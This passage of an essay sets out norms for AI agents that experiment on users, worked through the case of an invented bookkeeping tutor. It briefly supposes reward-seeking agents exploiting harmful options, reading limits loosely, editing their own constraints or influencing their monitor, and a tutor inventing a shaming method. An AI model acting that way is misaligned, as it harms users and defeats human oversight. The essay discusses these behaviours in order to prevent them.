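for every person $x$ in the group. The formula uses the largest expected loss, rather than the average across the range, because the agent doesn't choose options evenly. If one corner of the range earns a high reward by harming people, an agent that maximises reward will tend to find it. A range that would be safe for a careful doctor may therefore be too wide for a learning agent.

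A board can combine the two methods by approving a range for options whose worst case is mild and easy to reverse, and examining anything else individually. Medicine already makes a similar division. Investigators carry out planned adaptations under the protocol, while unplanned changes, as Baas and colleagues note, typically go to an oversight committee that assesses their validity and impact.

### Are review boards worth having?

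Critics of review boards have a serious case, because boards can delay useful work and sometimes stop it. More than a hundred intensive care units in Michigan used a short checklist to prevent infections from catheters, and these infections fell by up to two thirds. The project only encouraged standard precautions. In 2007 federal officials nevertheless decided that collecting the results was research that should have had full board review, and data collection stopped. The officials relented early the next year.

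Boards also disagree about the same study, and there is little evidence that they protect people. A 2011 review of research on US boards by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found many studies of how boards work but almost nothing on whether they made participants safer. Members of a hospital's board may also know very little about machine learning, so they could read that an agent "learns from user ratings" without realising that this rewards flattery.

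The complaint that review causes delay applies most to examining every study in full, and much less to approving a range of experiments once. Review can also be proportionate to risk. The Common Rule already exempts some brief, harmless tasks with adults who agree beforehand, and lets a single board member approve many other low-risk studies. An operator that only rearranges menus shouldn't need an outside board, just a written range approved by a team that doesn't profit from the result.

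The lack of evidence that boards work is harder to answer. Boards may prevent harm mainly by discouraging investigators from proposing bad studies. That effect would be difficult to measure, but it is also convenient for boards' defenders to believe in it. The better argument for boards is that somebody has to decide how much risk participants may bear, and the operator has a financial interest in the decision. If boards decide badly, regulators should compare different kinds of board and publish the results.

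A review board can get some of the expertise it needs by appointing engineers and people who resemble the users. If the board approves a range within which the agent may experiment, its members can judge whether four hours in bed is dangerous without understanding the algorithm. They do need an independent engineer to confirm that the software keeps the agent within that range.

A board also needs the power to reject a study. The University of Zurich's committee could only advise the researchers behind the Reddit experiment, who went ahead without telling the forum's members.

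### Who may widen the range

The norm that follows is that someone outside the operator's product team, and for serious risks outside the operator altogether, should fix the range of options. The agent may narrow that range but may not widen it. If $K_t$ is the set of options open to the agent at time $t$, then

$$K_{t+1}\subseteq K_t$$

unless the outside body has approved an addition. The approval should also fix the purpose of the experiments, the reward, the people whom the agent may include and a date on which permission ends. Otherwise the agent could keep to the approved messages while starting to send them to children.

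The limits should be in software that the agent can't edit, as in AutoCog, and the agent shouldn't hold the password needed to publish anything outside them. An instruction to stay within the range isn't enough, because an agent under pressure to raise its reward may interpret it loosely. If an option might be outside the range, the agent should treat it as outside until a person decides. The same limits must apply to any agent it creates or instructs.

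This will sometimes keep a good idea from users. An agent that finds one can still propose it, with the staged evidence described earlier, and the board can then extend the range. But the agent shouldn't brief the board, for the same reason it shouldn't brief the monitor.

The operator shouldn't be able to keep applying to review boards until one approves its experiment. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had invented a medical device and submitted a fictitious study of it to three commercial review boards. Two refused, and the third approved it. An operator that applies to a second board should therefore have to disclose the first board's refusal and the reasons for it.

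## The norms applied to one case: a tutoring agent

In this invented case, an AI tutor prepares adults for a bookkeeping exam set by an outside body. Many of them fail the section on depreciation, which is how accounts record the falling value of equipment. The tutor has always taught this topic with a worked example, but it could also use an analogy or guiding questions. Learners take a quiz right after the explanation and the exam eight weeks later. About 400 learners reach the topic each week, or 20,000 over 50 weeks. The operator wants the tutor to find out which explanation works best and use it more often.

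The norms from the earlier sections apply to this tutor as follows:

- It may give a learner only explanations that a reasonable minority of informed teachers would recommend for that learner.
- No explanation may lower a learner's expected result by more than a set amount.
- Learners must know about the experiment and be able to refuse or leave without penalty.
- The tutor may not adapt to quiz scores until the operator has checked them against exam results.
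- The operator must fix the stopping rules in advance and give them to a monitor that the tutor cannot influence.
- Someone outside the product team sets the range of explanations, which the tutor may narrow but not widen.

### The protocol

Ten experienced bookkeeping teachers read samples of each explanation. For each explanation, at least three teachers would recommend it to an adult learner, so all three explanations are admissible. Teachers can make such judgements on a large scale. In *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons between study plans that different AI tutors had written for the same students.

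The teachers also estimate what a learner could lose. The most pessimistic teacher thinks the analogy would lower the chance of passing the exam section by 4 percentage points compared with the worked example, and the guiding questions would lower it by 2. Both figures are within the protocol's limit.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Starting odds | One third for each explanation, for 20 weeks |
| Loss limit | 5 percentage points off a learner's chance of passing |
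| First look at exam results | End of week 20, then weeks 30 and 40 |
| Odds after the first look | Thompson's rule on quiz scores, updated weekly, if the quiz passes its check |
| Minimum share | 5 per cent for each explanation still in the experiment |
| Stopping boundary | Remove an explanation whose exam pass rate is three standard errors below the leader's |
| Early alarm | Pause an explanation if its quiz pass rate over four weeks is ten points below the worked example's |
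| Fallback | The worked example |

The loss limit determines the date of the first look. The operator has to rule out the possibility that the explanation with the best quiz scores lowers the exam pass rate by more than 5 points. If about 60 per cent of learners pass, and the explanations are really equally good, an 80 per cent chance of ruling this out requires

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2(0.6)(0.4)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}505$$

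learners per explanation. The first 12 weeks supply 1,600 for each, and the last of them sit the exam in week 20.

The quiz can trigger the early alarm before anyone has checked the quiz itself, because a false alarm only returns learners to the usual explanation. Using the quiz to decide what most learners get requires better evidence.

*Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) describes two settings that make adaptive results easier to interpret. One is a burn-in period before the odds start to change, and the other is the batch size, the number of students between updates. The paper also points out that students who start early may behave differently from those who start late. The tutor's odds therefore stay fixed within each week, and the monitor compares learners only with others from the same week.

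A minimum share would not substitute well for the equal start. Li and colleagues, who developed the PostDiff method described earlier, also simulated Thompson's rule with a cap on its odds. On average, the capped rule detected a real difference 84 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for PostDiff and 93 per cent for equal allocation. They explain that when the arms are similar, the odds rarely become extreme enough for the cap to matter.

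The boundary is set as high as three standard errors because the monitor makes nine comparisons, one for each of three pairs of explanations at each of three looks. If the explanations are equally good, each comparison has a 0.27 per cent chance of showing a difference that large, so the chance of wrongly removing any explanation is at most about 2.4 per cent.

A limit on the tutor's total losses, like the one in *Conservative Bandits* (2016), would protect individual learners poorly. Suppose the tutor must keep at least 90 per cent of the passes that the worked example would have produced. If it has already taught 5,000 learners with the worked example and 3,000 passed, it could give the next 555 an explanation so bad that none of them passed, and still meet the limit. The protocol's limit is closer to the one in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026),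 which applies at each step. The protocol lets a pass rate of 60 per cent fall by at most 5 points, so every learner keeps at least about 92 per cent of the usual chance of passing.

Learners see this notice when they first open the topic:

> This tutor is comparing three explanations of depreciation. Each is recommended by some experienced teachers. A computer picks yours by chance, with equal odds at first. If quiz scores turn out to predict exam results well, it will later favour the explanation with the best scores. You may get one that has had lower scores so far. The results mainly help later learners. You can switch explanations or leave at any time without affecting your course.

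Below it are two buttons of the same size, one to join and one to get the worked example, neither selected in advance. A link gives the details, including that when people leave, the tutor deletes the records that identify them but keeps what it has already learned from them. The notice is deliberately short. The UK's Health Research Authority accepts simpler consent that focuses on what matters to a person's decision, particularly when a trial follows standard care and adds little risk.

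### How many learners get the worst explanation

Suppose that 64 per cent of learners pass after the guiding questions, 60 per cent after the worked example and 56 per cent after the analogy, and that these rates are the same for the quiz and the exam. Nobody knows this at the start. Suppose also that everyone joins, nobody switches, and the rates stay constant.

If the tutor used equal odds all year, a third of the 20,000 learners, or 6,667, would get the analogy. Under the protocol, 2,667 get it in the first 20 weeks. At the first look, the standard error of the difference between two explanations is about 1.7 points, so the boundary is a gap of about 5.2 points. The real gap between the guiding questions and the analogy is 8 points, which gives the monitor about a 95 per cent chance of removing the analogy then. If it survives, Thompson's rule would give it to almost nobody, so the minimum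 share sets its odds at 5 per cent, or 600 of the remaining 12,000 learners. The expected total is

$$2{,}667+0.05\times 600\approx 2{,}700$$

| Policy | Learners who get the analogy | Passes lost, compared with guiding questions for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the worked example for everyone | 0 | 800 |
| Equal odds all year | 6,667 | 800 |
| The protocol without the stopping boundary | about 3,270 | about 390 |
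| The full protocol | about 2,700 | about 350 |

The protocol produces about 450 more passes than never experimenting, but the adaptive odds contribute little to that gain. A fixed trial that ended in week 20 and then gave everyone the leading explanation would also have given the analogy to 2,667 learners, with only about a 1 per cent chance of wrongly ranking the worked example above the guiding questions. Exam results take eight weeks to arrive, and by the time the operator can trust the quiz, the experiment has nearly enough data to identify the best explanation. Adapting would be more useful if there were many more explanations or if the best one changed during the year.

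### Quiz scores rise and exam results fall

In a variant of this case, the quiz scores are reversed, so 64 per cent of learners pass after the analogy and 56 per cent after the guiding questions, while the exam results stay the same. Perhaps the analogy makes the topic feel easy but leaves learners unable to do the calculations.

Checking passes as well as quiz scores makes the biggest difference in this case. A tutor that adapted to quiz scores from the first learner could give the analogy to as many as 18,000 people and lose nearly 1,500 passes. Under the protocol, the monitor sees the reversal at the first look and almost certainly removes the analogy. If the tutor then splits the remaining learners equally between the other two explanations, the year's loss is about 560 passes.

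The check also loses some passes when the quiz is a good guide. If the tutor had adapted from the start, the minimum share would still have given each of the weaker explanations to at least 1,000 learners, losing at least 120 passes. Compared with adapting from the start, waiting 20 weeks therefore loses at most about 230 passes, and in the reversed case it saves about 900. Counting only passes, the check is worthwhile if the chance of such a reversal is more than about one in five.

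In some trials, people who performed better with AI help later performed worse without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in maths practice, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several other trials, including experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people. AI help improved immediate performance in those experiments, but later unaided performance fell by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

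*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), however, found that access to AI raised unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and those students were still ahead a week later. All these trials compared AI help with none, not one explanation with another, so the operator can't use them to estimate how likely a reversal is here, but they suggest that a one-in-five chance is plausible.

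### The learners are children

Children can't give valid consent, so the operator needs a parent's permission and should also ask the child. A parent's permission is a weaker justification for imposing a loss than an adult's own consent, so the limit should be lower, say 2 percentage points instead of 5. That limit would exclude the analogy before the experiment starts, because the most pessimistic teacher expects it to cause a loss of 4 points.

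The lower limit also makes the quiz much harder to check. Ruling out a loss of 2 points requires about 9,400 children per explanation, or 18,800 for the two that remain. At 400 children a week, that takes 47 weeks, and the last exam results arrive after the year is over. The tutor therefore can't adapt to quiz scores at all that year, and the children may spend it with the weaker explanation. Several schools could reduce the delay by pooling their results, but evidence from adults would not be enough on its own.

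A person can also check what the tutor writes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Expert tutors read every message the AI drafted and revised it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76.4 per cent of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed. If each of the 400 weekly learners received 20 messages and each check took half a minute, checking would take about 67 hours a week, or two full-time tutors.

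### The tutor invents a method that shames people

Suppose the tutor finds a fourth method. It tells learners who make a mistake that everyone else understood this the first time, and the exam pass rate goes up.

Part of the rise might come from weaker learners skipping the exam rather than from more learners passing. Suppose 1,600 learners get this treatment and 960 of them pass, as many as would have passed with the worked example. If 240 of the weaker learners feel so humiliated that they never sit the exam, the pass rate among those who do is 960 out of 1,360, or 71 per cent. The monitor should therefore count everyone who started the topic and treat a missed exam as a fail, which gives a pass rate of 60 per cent, the same as with the worked example.

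But if shaming worked, and 68 per cent of all learners who started went on to pass, the quiz results would match the exam results, no learner's chance of passing would fall, and the stopping boundary would remove the kinder explanations. Only the range of methods set from outside would block shaming. The teachers approved three explanations in a respectful tone, so the tutor can propose a fourth but can't try it on anyone.

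The teachers then have to decide whether it is admissible. Some would defend blunt criticism, and an adult who wants a strict tutor should be able to choose one. But hardly any would recommend humiliating a learner with a claim that is probably false. The loss limit also counted only exam passes, though a learner who passes but comes to dread the subject has lost something too. The operator should have included distress from the start.

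### A companion for people in distress

Finally, suppose the service is a chatbot that people talk to when they are lonely or desperate, and the three arms are ways of answering someone who says that life is hopeless. With the same numbers as before, 2,667 people get each style in the first 20 weeks. If 2 per cent of users would have a crisis anyway, each group would include about 53 of them. A harmful style that causes one extra crisis per thousand users would add about three. Two equally safe styles would typically differ by about ten through chance, so the harm would not trigger the stopping boundary.

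The decisive norm is the part of the loss limit that rules out any arm with a realistic chance of serious harm that the usual option doesn't carry. The other safeguards are weak here, because someone in despair will probably struggle to weigh a notice about an experiment, and leaving may mean losing the only company they have. Their ratings may also favour the wrong style, as the studies of flattering chatbots showed.

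The agent could still learn about minor things, such as how long its everyday replies should be. Clinicians should write its response to any mention of suicide, and the agent shouldn't be able to vary it. Comparing ways of talking someone through a crisis belongs in a clinical trial, with explicit consent and clinicians on hand.

### Which norm yields

Most of the norms are prohibitions, which can't conflict with each other because an operator can obey them all by running no experiments. A conflict arises only when one norm requires something that another forbids. For example, checking an outcome requires trying options on people, and a reliable comparison requires keeping some of them in each group.

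In such conflicts, protecting the participant from harm comes first, then honesty and the freedom to leave, then the quality of the evidence, and last the agent's reward. The tutor has to drop the analogy at once if new research in week 15 convinces every teacher on the panel that it misleads people, even though this spoils the comparison planned for week 20. If so many learners leave the analogy group that the result becomes unclear, the operator has to accept that. But if the guiding questions are merely ahead on the quiz in week 8, the tutor should keep the odds equal, because good evidence matters more than a few extra passes now.

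The norms are in this order because an operator can usually repeat a spoiled experiment but can't give someone back a failed exam or a bad month. Also, most of the people who bear the loss aren't the ones who benefit. The World Medical Association takes a similar view in its Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, which states that the goals of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants".

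Taken too literally, that would rule out even the equal start. Weak evidence also harms people, as the Michigan trial of the artificial lung showed. The need for evidence should therefore give way when an expected loss exceeds the limit or an option stops being admissible, but not whenever someone could do slightly better with another option.

Consent can relax one of the protections. An informed adult may volunteer for an explanation that no teacher recommends, as long as the expected loss is within the limit. The limit still applies to volunteers, because an operator that needs participants has an incentive to make a dangerous option sound attractive.

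Choosing the options carefully may also prevent more complaints than wording the notice carefully. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the famous scandals over online experiments arose because the options were objectionable in themselves. For example, the dating site OkCupid lied to users about how well they matched. No notice would have made that lie acceptable, though later studies suggest that some people dislike the experiment itself.

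### Would this stop people testing button colours?

An engineer might object that applying these norms to a website is absurd. In *Can I A/B Test That?*, Kohavi (2023) writes that people rarely propose an online test that could cause material harm, and that the usual objections come from industry habits or strong beliefs, which are poor reasons not to experiment.

The evidence on buttons supports this. One published test, based on 919 visits, found that rounding a button's corners increased clicks by 55 per cent. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison in three experiments with about 2 to 3 million users each. The estimated changes were all below 1 per cent, and none was statistically significant. Nobody was worse off for seeing either kind of corner. The paper also reports that Microsoft runs 100,000 such tests a year. Reviewing each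 for even one hour would take about 60 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time on tests like this one.

The operator's duties should therefore depend on the worst realistic loss to one person.

| Worst realistic loss | Example | Who approves the options | Check on the outcome | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that matters | Button colours | The operator, once for the whole class of tests | None | An automatic rule and occasional audits |
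| Small and recoverable | The tutor's explanations | A panel outside the product team | Against a slower result | An independent monitor with planned looks |
| Serious or lasting | Replies to people in distress | An independent review board | Against the person's condition, before any adapting | Outside experts who can stop it after a single case |

Disclosure rises in the same way, from a standing notice to explicit agreement.

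The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, already grades trials by risk. *Risk-Adapted Approach to clinical trials and Risk Assessments* describes two steps. The regulator classes a trial as type A, B or C according to how its use of a drug relates to the drug's licence, and a separate assessment covers weaknesses specific to that trial. Online tests also need the second step, because the type of change alone can be a misleading guide to risk. A new colour is harmless on most buttons, but a pale grey "cancel" button beside a bright green "renew" button could cost people money, so that test belongs in a higher grade.

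The operator will be tempted to grade its own tests too low, so an outside auditor should check a random sample. Even if the auditor finds no mistakes in a sample of 300 tests from the lowest grade, up to about 1,000 of 100,000 tests a year could still be misgraded, so the auditor should also follow up complaints.

### People who never asked to be studied

The opposite objection is that the norms are too weak. The learners came to pass an exam, not to take part in research. In the base case, the 2,667 people who got the analogy in the first 20 weeks had about 107 fewer passes than they would have had with the usual explanation, so some of them failed because of the experiment and will never know it.

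The A/B illusion that Meyer (2015) described applies here. Keeping the worked example for all 20,000 learners would have led to 800 fewer passes than using the guiding questions, and nobody would have asked the learners' permission for that either. This is a good reason to experiment, but it doesn't justify the experiment to the learners who got the analogy, because other people's passes don't make up for the ones they lost.

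It is better for the tutor to ask. The two equal buttons do this, and they cause little delay if most people agree. If 80 per cent join, the 4,800 learners needed for the first look arrive in 15 weeks instead of 12, and the look moves from week 20 to week 23. If only 30 per cent join, it moves to week 48, when hardly any of the year's learners are left to benefit. The operator should accept that delay. It can explain the experiment better or lower the possible loss, but it shouldn't select "join" in advance and count people who didn't notice as having agreed.

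The objection is also about groups. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the comments that covert AI accounts posted in the Reddit experiment, points out that ethics rules focus on individual consent, but such experiments can also break a community's shared norms. It suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community. The tutor's operator could put a few learners on the panel that approves explanations. These learners couldn't consent for anyone else, but they might notice a problem the teachers missed.

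The objection partly holds for button colours, because the operator won't ask each person first. Someone who minds being studied, even harmlessly, has only the standing notice and the switch to turn experiments off. That seems acceptable when nobody has anything to lose, provided the switch is easy to find and works.
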